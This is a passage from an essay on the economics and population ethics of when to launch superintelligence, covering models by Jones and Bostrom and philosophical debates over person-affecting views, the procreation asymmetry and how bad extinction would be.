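Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth outweighs that. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% growth.

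How soon this happens depends here on the curvature of consumption, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value. The table gives the results for three levels of this curvature.

| Curvature of consumption | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

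At a curvature of 1, each year of growth adds a tenth of a year's consumption to the value of a year of life, so that value takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. At a curvature of 2, the planner is far more cautious. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year in which someone consumes c is worth 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%.

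The results change again if AI also reduces mortality. The planner adds up people's years, so extra years do not lose value as extra spending does. For example, if the yearly chance of dying falls from 1% to 0.5% and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year, the years ahead are worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody becomes richer. For anyone with a curvature of 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on longer life rather than wealth.

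In Jones's model, waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model for effective altruists in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adding safety progress during a pause and economic growth that does not depend on AI. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. The program had returned a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, the model's best choice is a pause in some cases.

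### Paying for safety

Economists who count only the living can also argue for caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers use to decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, not the sum for which they would sell their lives. Roughly, 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

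By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how much risk the spending removes. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion in the United States, even if future generations are given no weight.

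A March 2025 draft of the paper compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That was far less than $10 million per life would have justified, which suggests that a country will actually pay less than that value implies. The larger uncertainty is what the money would achieve. If a government spent $300 billion on safety research that had no effect on the risk, the money would be wasted, however much its citizens valued their lives. Gilson (2026) describes Jones as worried both about people using AI to engineer a deadly virus and about AI itself wiping out humanity. The same programme might help with only one of these.

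In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about AI, nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument based on the interests of the far future would go too far, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and democratic governments could not base a policy on such an argument.

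If a programme reduced the risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a thousand for each of 340 million Americans, it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth $3.4 trillion by Jones's figure.

The same standard can support both paying a year's income to avoid a 1% risk and launching superintelligence at a 90% risk, because these are different choices. The high threshold compares launching with not launching at all, while Jones asks how much to pay for a safer future that still includes AI. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's 1,400 years should be willing to pay even more for safety, because each percentage point of risk at launch then reduces life expectancy by 14 years. At $10 million for 40 years, those 14 years are worth $3.5 million per person.

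### The old, the sick and the young

Money might make everyone safer, but waiting helps some people and harms others. If a launch carries a 50% risk today and safety research reduces that risk by 10% a year, it would carry a 6% risk in 20 years. The table shows two people's chances of living to see a successful launch, assuming each person's yearly risk of death stays the same until the launch.

| | Launch today | Launch in 20 years |
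|---|---|---|
| An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly risk of death | 50% | 11% |
| A 25-year-old with a 0.5% yearly risk of death | 50% | 85% |

An 85-year-old cannot wait for better odds, so a later, safer launch of advanced AI is of little use to him, while a healthy 25-year-old will probably still be alive for it. A 25-year-old with advanced cancer is in much the same position as the 85-year-old.

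If there were one such old person for every young one, the old would lose slightly more by waiting than the young would gain. But there are many more young people than old ones. With nine young people for each old person, giving extra weight to the interests of the old would favour launching today only if those interests counted more than eight times as much as those of the young. If the dates being compared were closer together, a smaller weight could be enough.

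Bostrom's case for launching AI earlier for the sake of the worse off depends partly on who will die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows but does not close the gap in how many years people have left.

It is less obvious that old people are worse off, because they have fewer years ahead but have already had more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim just from having lived for less time, and suggests comparing the total length of each person's life instead.

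Bostrom reckons that in rich countries, people of about 80 have the shortest expected total lifespan, because centenarians have already outlived most people and children can expect decades of medical progress. Giving priority to those with the shortest expected total lifespan would again favour an earlier launch. In poor countries, where more infants die, he does not claim to know how the age groups would compare.

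All of this compares the lives people would have if nobody launched superintelligence, but a failed launch would change who was worst off. If it killed a six-year-old, that child would have had a far shorter life than any 80-year-old who died while waiting, and someone who gives priority to those who end up with the least should give the child's death extra weight. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for people who are poor or ill than for people who are merely old.

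### Outcomes worse than death

The thresholds above assume that the worst a launch could do is kill people. The reader of Bostrom's paper who feared inescapable servitude thought it would typically result when alignment nearly succeeds, because AI might obey only a few powerful people. A second reader replied that masters have no economic use for servants once machines do everything better. The first thought this reply overlooked that powerful people have often enjoyed dominating others for its own sake.

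Some readers expected the powerful to be selfish rather than cruel, and so willing to help the poor when it required almost no sacrifice. One imagined a comfortable world whose inhabitants had been brainwashed into gratitude towards their ruler, and thought this might still be better than a world with disease and death. Others expected that at least a few people with unlimited power would use it sadistically. Many past rulers were cruel, but all of them depended on their subjects to some extent, so it is hard to know how much their behavior reveals about people with unlimited power.

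The threshold can allow for such outcomes. Let a fraction s of failures leave people alive in a condition bad enough to cancel out the good in w ordinary lives. The highest risk worth taking is then

(B − 1)/(B + sw).

With Bostrom's curvature, B is 14 and the threshold is 93%. If one failure in ten were as bad as success would be good, w would also be 14 and the threshold would fall to 84%. If those failures were ten times worse, the threshold would be 46%. Medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them alive in misery for just as long, so this possibility gets worse as the achievable lifespan grows.

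A low probability of extinction would not protect people from tyranny, because a tyrant's superintelligence might do exactly what its maker wanted and kill nobody. In Bostrom's model, that would count as a successful launch, since everyone would survive and might live for a very long time.

Life without superintelligence also includes torture, slavery and illnesses that some people find worse than death. Someone whose life is already that bad has strong reason to want an early launch, unless it could leave them alive and even worse off.

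## Whether people who never exist lose anything

If a failed launch of superintelligence killed everyone, it would also prevent all future people from being born. Bostrom's models leave those people out. One defence of this is that people who never exist lose nothing.

The usual explanation of why death is bad supports this defence. Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that if death is bad, it is bad because of what it takes away. Almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking up, because the coma offers none of the things they want from life, such as activity, thought and company. On this view, which philosophers call the deprivation account, a 25-year-old killed by a failed launch loses the years she would otherwise have had.

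Nagel argues that a misfortune has to happen to someone, but that person need not be around to notice it. A dead woman can therefore lose something, even though she does not exist either. His example is an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him like a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, and a full stomach keeps him happy, but we still pity him because of who he was and what he could have become.

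People who are never conceived do not exist at any time. Nagel writes that Beethoven may have regretted having no children, but that their absence was no misfortune for the children themselves. He also thinks that everyone who has been born is fortunate to have been born. If he is right about both, creating someone can be good for them even though failing to create them is not bad for the person who would have existed.

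The Roman poet Lucretius thought it irrational to fear death, since nobody is upset by the eternity before their birth. Nagel answers that someone who dies at 30 could have lived to 31, but could not have been born much earlier, because a child born much earlier would have been someone else.

Nagel is less sure that death in old age is a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and perhaps the same is true of a limit that applies to every human being. But people experience their own future as open-ended, and he thinks it might be terrible to die even at 806. If superintelligence could provide centuries of healthy life, death could deprive people of that possibility, and the comparison with the mole would no longer fit.

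### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think that a couple should not have a child who would live in constant agony. Few think that a couple must have another child just because the child would be happy. The procreation asymmetry combines these two judgments:

1. If a person's life would not be worth living, that is in itself a moral reason not to create them.
2. If a person's life would be worth living, that is not in itself a moral reason to create them.

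"In itself" means leaving aside the effects on everyone else, including the parents and any existing children. A couple may have plenty of other reasons to want a baby.

Utilitarianism holds that people should bring about as much happiness as possible. A stock objection is that this would oblige everyone to have as many children as possible, provided that the children were more happy than miserable. Narveson (1967) replied in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that calculations of happiness presuppose the people whose happiness is in question. On his view, parents who have a miserable child have made someone miserable, but parents who decide against having a happy one have deprived nobody. Thornley quotes Narveson's 1973 slogan for this view in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

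McMahan named the asymmetry in 1981, in his first published paper. He found it intuitively compelling but "extraordinarily difficult to defend or justify", and he said the same 27 years later. In a later article, he defended a weaker asymmetry, under which there is some moral reason to create people who would be well off, but a stronger reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

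The difficulty is that Narveson's argument seems to apply to misery as well. If an unborn child's happiness cannot be a reason to have it, because there is no child yet, it is hard to see how its misery could be a reason not to. One reply is that the miserable child would exist to complain if its parents had it, whereas the happy child would never exist to complain if they didn't. But the happy child would also exist to be glad if its parents had it, and someone who counts the complaint needs a reason to ignore the gladness.

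### Which people count

Person-affecting views differ over which people count. The differences matter most for people born while humanity waits to launch superintelligence. About 130 million babies are born each year, so more than six billion people would be born during a fifty-year delay. The table compares four views.

| Whose interests count | Choosing between launching now and in fifty years | Choosing between launching in fifty years and never |
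|---|---|---|
| People alive now | People alive now | People alive now |
| People who will exist whatever we do | People alive now | People alive now and people born during the delay |
| People who actually exist at some time | People alive now and anyone later born in fact | People alive now and anyone later born in fact |
| Everyone who might exist, because existence can be a benefit | Everyone whom either choice might create | Everyone whom either choice might create |

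Bostrom uses the first view. Suppose that in fifty years ten billion people are alive, four billion of whom are alive today, and that a launch then has a 2% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 200 million, but today's planner counts only 80 million of them. The planner also sets the launch date too early for the people who will be alive then, because those the planner counts will all be over fifty and have little time to wait, while the younger majority could comfortably wait for a safer launch.

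The first view has stranger implications over longer periods. Hardly anyone alive today will be alive in 150 years, so on this view launching superintelligence then at a 99% risk would be hardly worse than launching it at a 1% risk. Bostrom does not offer the view as a complete morality, and this implication is a good reason not to use it as one.

On the second view, someone counts only if they will exist whichever option people choose. If one option is to launch today, which might kill everyone, nobody yet to be conceived is certain to exist, and the view agrees with Bostrom's. But suppose launching today is no longer an option, and the world would follow the same course for fifty years whether or not a launch came at the end. People born in those years will then exist either way, so their interests count in full. A child born next year could therefore count fully in this comparison but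 not at all in the first.

The third view counts everyone who actually lives, including people not yet born. If people wait fifty years and the launch then kills everyone, the children born during the delay count, because they were real people who would have lived longer without the launch. But who actually lives depends partly on the decision, which makes the view hard to apply before deciding. If a couple have a miserable child, the child's misery counts and they did wrong, but if they don't have the child, there is no actual child whose misery would have counted against having it.

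On the fourth view, a good life benefits the person who gets it, even though that person would not have been worse off without it. People born during a delay therefore benefit from the delay. But a successful launch today would also be followed by births, mostly of different people, who would benefit from the launch. Waiting helps mainly by making it more likely that there will be any future births at all.

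### How the launch date changes who is born

A person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Launching superintelligence, or delaying it, would change where people worked, whom they met and when they went to bed. Within a few generations, a different launch date would result in an almost entirely different set of people.

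Suppose a hurried launch leaves a few powerful people in control, and their subjects in 2150 have lives only just worth living. A more careful launch would have led to a free and happy world, with different people in it. The subjects cannot complain that the haste made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and his *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the classic statement of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* stresses that it applies to far more than parents' decisions about when to have a child.

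The problem does not apply to every harm to people born after the decision. If a launch fifty years from now killed a ten-year-old, that child would have lived longer had the people in charge cancelled the launch that morning. But the choice of a launch date can make few people in the distant future better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Thornley derives the problem from two claims that many person-affecting views share: that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, and that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. If both are true, creating Bobby with a wonderful life (welfare level 100) is no better than creating Amy with a barely good one (welfare level 1). Narrow person-affecting views allow people to create Amy instead, while wide views require them to create Bobby.

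Narrow views have gained supporters, but they have an awkward implication for when to launch advanced AI. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a case in which Adam, who stands for the present generation, could accept a slightly worse life so that different people, with much better lives, come after him. On a narrow view he may have to refuse. He would have a complaint if he made the sacrifice, but if he didn't, the people who came after him would have slightly good lives and no complaint. A year's delay that made existing people even slightly worse off could then be wrong, even if it meant that future people had much better lives.

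### Broome's argument against neutrality

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that adding happy people to the world cannot be neutral in the ordinary sense. Suppose Ben might never exist, might have a modest life at a welfare level of 60, or might have a better one at 80. Nobody else is affected. The argument has four steps:

1. If adding Ben is neutral, a world with Ben at 60 is exactly as good as a world without him.
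2. For the same reason, a world with Ben at 80 is exactly as good as a world without him.
3. Two worlds that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so Ben at 60 is as good as Ben at 80.
4. But Ben at 80 is better, because it is better for Ben and worse for nobody.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. The comparisons can all be consistent only if adding a person is neutral at no more than one level of welfare. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse. Appealing to the non-identity problem does not resolve the contradiction, because Ben is the same person in both worlds that contain him.

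Some defenders of neutrality reply that the worlds with and without Ben are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. Many choices seem like this. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers another $500 a year. If both worlds with Ben are incomparable with the world without him, the world with Ben at 80 can be better than the world with Ben at 60 without contradiction.

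Broome objected that neutrality of this kind can cancel out real harms. To see how, add Ann, who already exists.

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 50 | Never exists |
| Ben at no cost to Ann | 50 | 60 |
| Ben at a small cost to Ann | 49 | 80 |

The third world is better than the second, since Ben gains 20 and Ann loses only 1. So if the third were worse than Ann alone, the second would be too. But the second differs from Ann alone only in containing Ben, and according to the reply, adding him does not make things worse. The third world therefore cannot be worse than Ann alone, even though it harms Ann and adds only a person whose existence is supposed to be neutral.

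A delay in launching superintelligence would resemble the third world. Some people now alive would die before it ended, and billions of others would be born. If their births made the delay incomparable with an immediate launch, nobody could say that the deaths made the delay worse. Someone who hoped to exclude future people and count only the living would often be unable to rank the options.

Another reply concerns what people may do, rather than which worlds are better. Thornley defines person-affecting views as those on which, other things being equal, people are permitted but not required to create someone with a good life. On such a view, people could be permitted either to create Ben at 80 or not to create him, yet be wrong to create him at 60 when he could have had 80. These judgments are consistent because two permissible options need not be equally good. This preserves neutrality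 about what people may do, but its defenders must still explain why Ben's happiness should count in one choice and not in the other.

### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Johann Frick defended the asymmetry in his Harvard dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), and developed his explanation of it in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He thinks that reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and that it is a mistake to treat well-being as something to produce as much of as possible.

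Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep more of them. Similarly, anyone who creates a person should make sure that person has a good life. People meet this standard if they create someone happy or create nobody, and they violate it if they create someone miserable. Frick adds that anyone choosing which of two people to create has a reason to create the one for whom they can better meet the standard. This gives the wide verdict that they should create Bobby rather than Amy.

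In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but question whether it explains the asymmetry as he intends. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Frick's paper is widely regarded as the best existing defence of the asymmetry but argues that it makes three conceptual errors, including using the term "state-regarding reasons" in two different senses.

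The comparison with promises also seems weaker for happiness than for misery. Keeping a promise is valuable mostly because breaking it would have let someone down, so a world without promises is no worse for having no kept ones. A happy life, by contrast, appears to contain things worth having for their own sake. Frick's account will seem natural to people who already doubt that happy lives have this kind of value, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

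### Amy, Bobby and the levers

Thornley argues that every person-affecting view fails, whatever explanation its supporters give. He argues against narrow views by adding an option to the choice between Amy and Bobby.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Suppose people can create Amy alone with a welfare of 1, Bobby alone with a welfare of 100, or both with a welfare of 10 each. A narrow view permits creating Amy alone when the only alternative is Bobby alone. If it still permits this when creating both is an option, it lets people give Amy a barely good life when they could have made her ten times better off and equal to Bobby, whose life would also be good. If it permits creating both, it lets people reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even classical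 utilitarians, whom critics often accuse of sacrificing people for numbers, would forbid that, because it lowers total welfare from 100 to 20.

The remaining possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible option. Then adding an option that nobody may choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was previously allowed. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter returned to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser replied that in that case he would have the blueberry.

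What people may do often depends on their alternatives. Someone who can rescue only one stranger from a fire does well to rescue one, but does wrong to rescue only one if they could just as easily rescue two. In that case, the new option is the one they should take. It is harder to see why a new option that they must not take would change what else they may do, but a committed defender of narrow views might accept that it does as the least bad of the three verdicts.

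Wide views avoid this problem because they never permit choosing Amy alone. Thornley objects to them with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from existing at level 100. If the levers are tied together, pulling them amounts to choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid. If the levers are separate, each pull looks permissible by itself, because creating Amy is optional and so is declining to create Bobby. It would be odd if the wrongness of pulling both levers depended on whether they were tied together.

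One could reply that the string matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley answers with a case involving four buttons, which create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. The reply implies that someone with all four buttons is allowed to create Amy alone, which goes against the spirit of wide views.

A wide view could instead make it wrong to pull the second lever for anyone who has pulled the first. A woman who once had a child with a barely good life would then have to have another, happier child if she could, even decades later. Some philosophers think a good plan can oblige people to take later steps that would otherwise be optional. But Amy already exists when the second choice comes, and that choice does not affect her, so it is unclear for whose sake the earlier choice should matter.

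This affects decisions about superintelligence if people make them in stages. A government might set a launch date once, or review it every year. On a wide view, the single decision could be wrong and the series of yearly decisions permissible, even if the same people would end up living the same lives either way.

In a companion paper, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers people who split in two. If a machine could divide a woman into two people who each remembered her life, it would be unclear whether the machine had created an extra person or extended her life. Anyone who gives these two outcomes very different weight would need to decide which had occurred.

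Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, people are required to create those who would have good lives, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction. *It's Good To Create Happy People* goes further and rates the case against person-affecting views as about as good as any in philosophy. That is too confident, since each of the odd verdicts these views imply has defenders, and so do odd verdicts on the other side. Thornley's argument also does not determine how strong the reason to create happy people is, so that reason might justify enormous sacrifices or only break ties.

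### Lives not worth living

According to the first half of the asymmetry, we have a reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable. Any long future will contain some miserable lives. If the happy lives can't count in favour of creating people, all the reasons about future people favour having no future.

In an example from Thomas, Adam can live alone at a welfare level of 10, or Eve, Cain and Abel can exist as well. Eve and Cain would have pretty good lives, but Abel's would be slightly bad, at −1. Abel would have a complaint if he existed, and nobody would have one if Adam lived alone. A theory that counts only complaints therefore implies that Adam should be the last person.

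In a larger population, these complaints could outweigh even the deaths of everyone now alive. If one life in a hundred is not worth living, about 1.3 million such lives begin each year at the present birth rate, and after some 6,000 years they would outnumber the people alive today. If humanity would otherwise continue in the same way for longer than that, someone who thought preventing one such life as important as preventing one death could welcome a launch of superintelligence that killed everyone painlessly. They could hold this view without hating humanity or thinking most lives bad.

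If only complaints count, it can be wrong to have children even when they would be happy. Thornley describes a couwho could have twins, one with a wellbeing of 99 and the other with 100, or the reverse. Whichever twin gets 99 can complain that they could have had 100. On this view, the couple should therefore have no children, although both twins would have had wonderful lives. Splitting the parents' time equally would not remove the complaints, since each twin could have had slightly more than half.

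A view can avoid this if happiness can justify creating someone without requiring it. Thomas borrows this distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. For example, a person may be allowed to break a promise to save their own leg, but not obliged to. Eve's and Cain's happiness could then make it permissible to create Abel too. Pummer proposes a view of this kind in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where suffering in a future life is a reason that can require people not to create that life, while happiness in it is a reason that can only permit them to create it.

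This makes having a future permissible but optional. If Eve's and Cain's happiness can justify Abel's misery, it can presumably also justify a small loss to Adam, who is already alive. Thomas calls this the soft verdict. The hard verdict is that nobody may make existing people any worse off just to create more happy ones.

The hard verdict protects Ann in the earlier example, but it makes the pairwise verdicts difficult to combine. The chooser should leave Ann alone rather than harm her slightly to add Ben at 80, and should add Ben at 80 with that slight harm rather than at 60 with none. Yet the chooser may either leave Ann alone or add Ben at 60. If "ought to choose" worked like "taller than", the first two verdicts would make leaving her alone obligatory in the third case. Choices among launching now, waiting and never launching could have the same structure, so comparing them two at a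 time might not identify a single best option. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majorities can similarly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Nobody deciding when to launch superintelligence can choose between certain futures, and the asymmetry does not say what to do about a 20% chance of billions of happy lives. Thomas tries to extend it using three principles, which he illustrates with a coin toss:

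1. If Adam gets one pair of results on heads and another on tails, swapping the pairs between heads and tails makes no difference.
2. If Adam and Eve swap places on heads, that makes no difference either.
3. Adding people whose prospects exactly copy those of the people already involved changes nothing.

He proves that, given these principles, how a theory ranks outcomes that are certain determines how it ranks risky ones. A theory that maximizes total welfare when outcomes are certain must maximize expected total welfare when they are risky. Less obviously, a theory that maximizes average welfare when outcomes are certain must, under risk, maximize the expected total divided by the expected number of people, rather than the expected average. Suppose a fair coin toss produces one person with welfare 100 on heads and nine people with welfare 10 each on tails. The expected average is 55, but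 the expected total, 95, divided by the expected number of people, 5, is 19.

Thomas then applies the theorem to a view that is both wide and hard, which he thinks is probably the most popular combination. The view compares two options by adding up three things. It counts the welfare of people who exist in both. It matches people who exist only in one option with an equal number who exist only in the other, and compares their welfare. If any people are left over, it ignores them when their lives would be good and counts their welfare when their lives would be bad. Under uncertainty, it uses expected numbers and expected welfare instead of the actual ones.

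Suppose launching now has a 50% chance of leading to 100 billion future people, and waiting has an 80% chance of leading to 100 billion different ones. The expected numbers are 50 billion and 80 billion, so the view matches 50 billion people from each option and treats the other 30 billion as surplus.

| Average welfare of future people if people launch now | Average welfare if they wait | Effect of future people on the choice |
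|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | None |
| 60 | 70 | 500 billion in favour of waiting |
| −5 | −5 | 150 billion against waiting |

In the first row, waiting makes it much more likely that future people will exist, but this counts for nothing, so only the interests of people now alive matter. In the second row, waiting also makes future lives better, and the gain for the 50 billion matched people is larger than the total welfare of eight billion people at 60. In the third row, the launch that is more likely to kill everyone is better on this view, because future lives would be bad on average and a failed launch would prevent them.

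On this view, the surplus matters as a whole, so enough happy people can compensate for a few miserable ones. It therefore does not favour extinction merely because some future lives would be bad. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for another person's agony will reject the view.

Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even if they give no weight to the number of good ones. On the wide, hard view, a safety team that made extinction less likely would help people now alive, provided the future was good on average. Making a lasting tyranny less likely would also help the people born under whatever government came next.

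## Why extinction may be worse than the death of every living person

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. He asked which is greater, the difference between peace and the 99% war or the difference between the two wars.

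At today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion and leave 80 million alive. A war that killed everyone would kill those 80 million as well. Counting deaths alone, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit predicted that most people would consider the first difference greater, but he believed the second was very much greater, because a few survivors could rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and he thought the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. A war that left nobody alive could therefore prevent nearly all of human history.

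Parfit thought people could regret extinction for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had, and others would regret the loss of the science, art and moral progress that humanity might still have achieved. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will probably reject the argument from happiness but can still accept the argument from achievement. For example, it would be a pity if nobody ever proved a theorem that mathematicians had worked on for centuries, regardless of who might have proved it.

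Parfit's judgment also depends on the survivors' prospects. If the future matters so much that today's deaths are negligible by comparison, the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war only if survivors of the 99% war have a better than even chance of recovering. If their chance were 30%, the 99% war would already have destroyed 70% of the future's expected value.

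### Dying out and being gone

In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of dying out from the condition of no longer existing. Almost everybody agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the condition is bad, good or neither. On *further-loss views*, the absence of any more people is bad in addition to any harm to the last ones. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if there were no more people, though many who think so would not want anyone killed to bring this about.

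Torres imagines two disasters that each kill ten billion people, one in a world of eleven billion and the other in a world of ten billion. On an equivalence view, the two are equally bad if the victims suffer equally. On a further-loss view, the second is worse because nobody is left to carry on. This comparison isolates the disagreement better than Parfit's wars do, because the number of deaths is the same in both worlds.

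Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a position close to the equivalence view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many happy lives, end rational life and civilization, bring existing people pain or early death, and harm them psychologically. She concludes that only the last two, the harms to existing people, can make it wrong, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle.

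This conclusion is only about wrongdoing. Someone could accept it and still think extinction a great loss, as they might if an asteroid caused it and nobody was to blame. Nor does it excuse a reckless launch of superintelligence, since killing eight billion people against their will would be about as wrong as an act could be. But if extinction involves no loss beyond the deaths of living people, planners can compare the deaths from a failed launch directly with the deaths from waiting, as Bostrom does.

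### A world without successors

To test whether extinction involves a loss beyond early deaths, one can imagine that everyone now alive lives a long life and no one else is ever born. They freely choose not to have more children because they all prefer other things, and they die content. At the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, they would live for 1,400 years on average, and the last of eight billion people would die about 33,000 years from now.

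On Bostrom's person-affecting standard, this world without successors is far better than the ordinary human future and lacks nothing. Finneron-Burns would presumably find nothing wrong with it either, since everyone chose it and it harms no one. On an impersonal view that adds up good years of life, its main fault is that it ends. Its eight billion people would live about 11 trillion years in total, as many as an ordinary population of the same size would live in 1,400 years. If humanity would otherwise last much longer than that, with lives about as good, the world without successors is worse on this view.

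The argument from achievement is less conclusive. Future people, with centuries more practice, might write better music and prove harder theorems than we do. They would have more time for this than has passed since people painted the caves at Lascaux, but the work would eventually stop.

Many readers will feel uneasy about this world, perhaps because they imagine the last woman alive spending a century alone. Her loneliness would harm an existing person, so it would not be evidence of a further loss. If readers still feel uneasy after supposing that the last thousand people die peacefully on the same day, they probably think that extinction is bad in itself.

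### Two deals

One LessWrong reader used a similar comparison to criticize Bostrom's models, pointing out that a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable under the simplest model. It should then be equally acceptable, the reader argued, to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years.

The reader later extended the argument to the models that choose a launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 5% a year, launching after just under nine years, when the risk is 32%, gives people now alive the longest lives on average. The table compares taking that risk with a deal that would certainly kill 32% of people, chosen at random, and give everyone else the same long life.

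| | 32% chance that everyone dies | Certainty that 32% of people die |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of surviving | 68% | 68% |
| Expected deaths among eight billion people | 2.56 billion | 2.56 billion |
| Average further years of life | 952 | 952 |
| Chance that survivors can have successors | 68% | 100% |

Anyone who counts only the expected life-years of people now alive has no reason to prefer either deal. If later generations matter even slightly, the gamble is worse, because it has a 32% chance of preventing them from ever existing. This assumes that the 5.4 billion survivors of the certain deal could have as good a future as eight billion people, but the certain deal would still be better if their future were worth more than 68% as much as that of the eight billion.

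The reader then argued that the certain deal is clearly horrible, because it kills a large share of humanity so that the others can prosper. If the gamble is even worse, following a model that supports it means choosing the best time to do something terrible.

Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. He added that some egalitarians would object to a lottery because it leaves people with radically unequal lives, even though their chances were equal. The reader admitted overlooking this inequality but did not think it undermined the argument.

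Bostrom's first reply is the better one. The gamble has worse outcomes, but the certain deal is horrible partly because we imagine somebody carrying out the killings. But if there were no killers, and a launch were instead certain to release a gas that killed 32% of people at random, most of us would presumably still be appalled by a decision to go ahead.

The reply about inequality is less persuasive, because it favours the gamble on the grounds that a failure would leave nobody alive to be better off than the dead. A more ordinary objection to the certain deal is grief. Its survivors would mourn 2.56 billion people, while a failed gamble would leave nobody to mourn, so the two deals may differ in happiness even though they are equal in life-years. The reader suggested selecting those who die in whole groups of family and friends, which would reduce the grief but not make the deal much more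 attractive.

### Projects that need successors

People can care about later generations for reasons other than those generations' welfare. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also uses the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, so humanity can end without anyone dying early.

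Scheffler thinks many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they now do. A researcher who expects a cure for a cancer to take sixty years would have little reason to look for it. People might also see less point in writing novels, studying history or reforming a parliament, even though they could still finish the work. Yet everyone knows they will die, and most people carry on cheerfully. He concludes that the existence of strangers after our deaths matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival.

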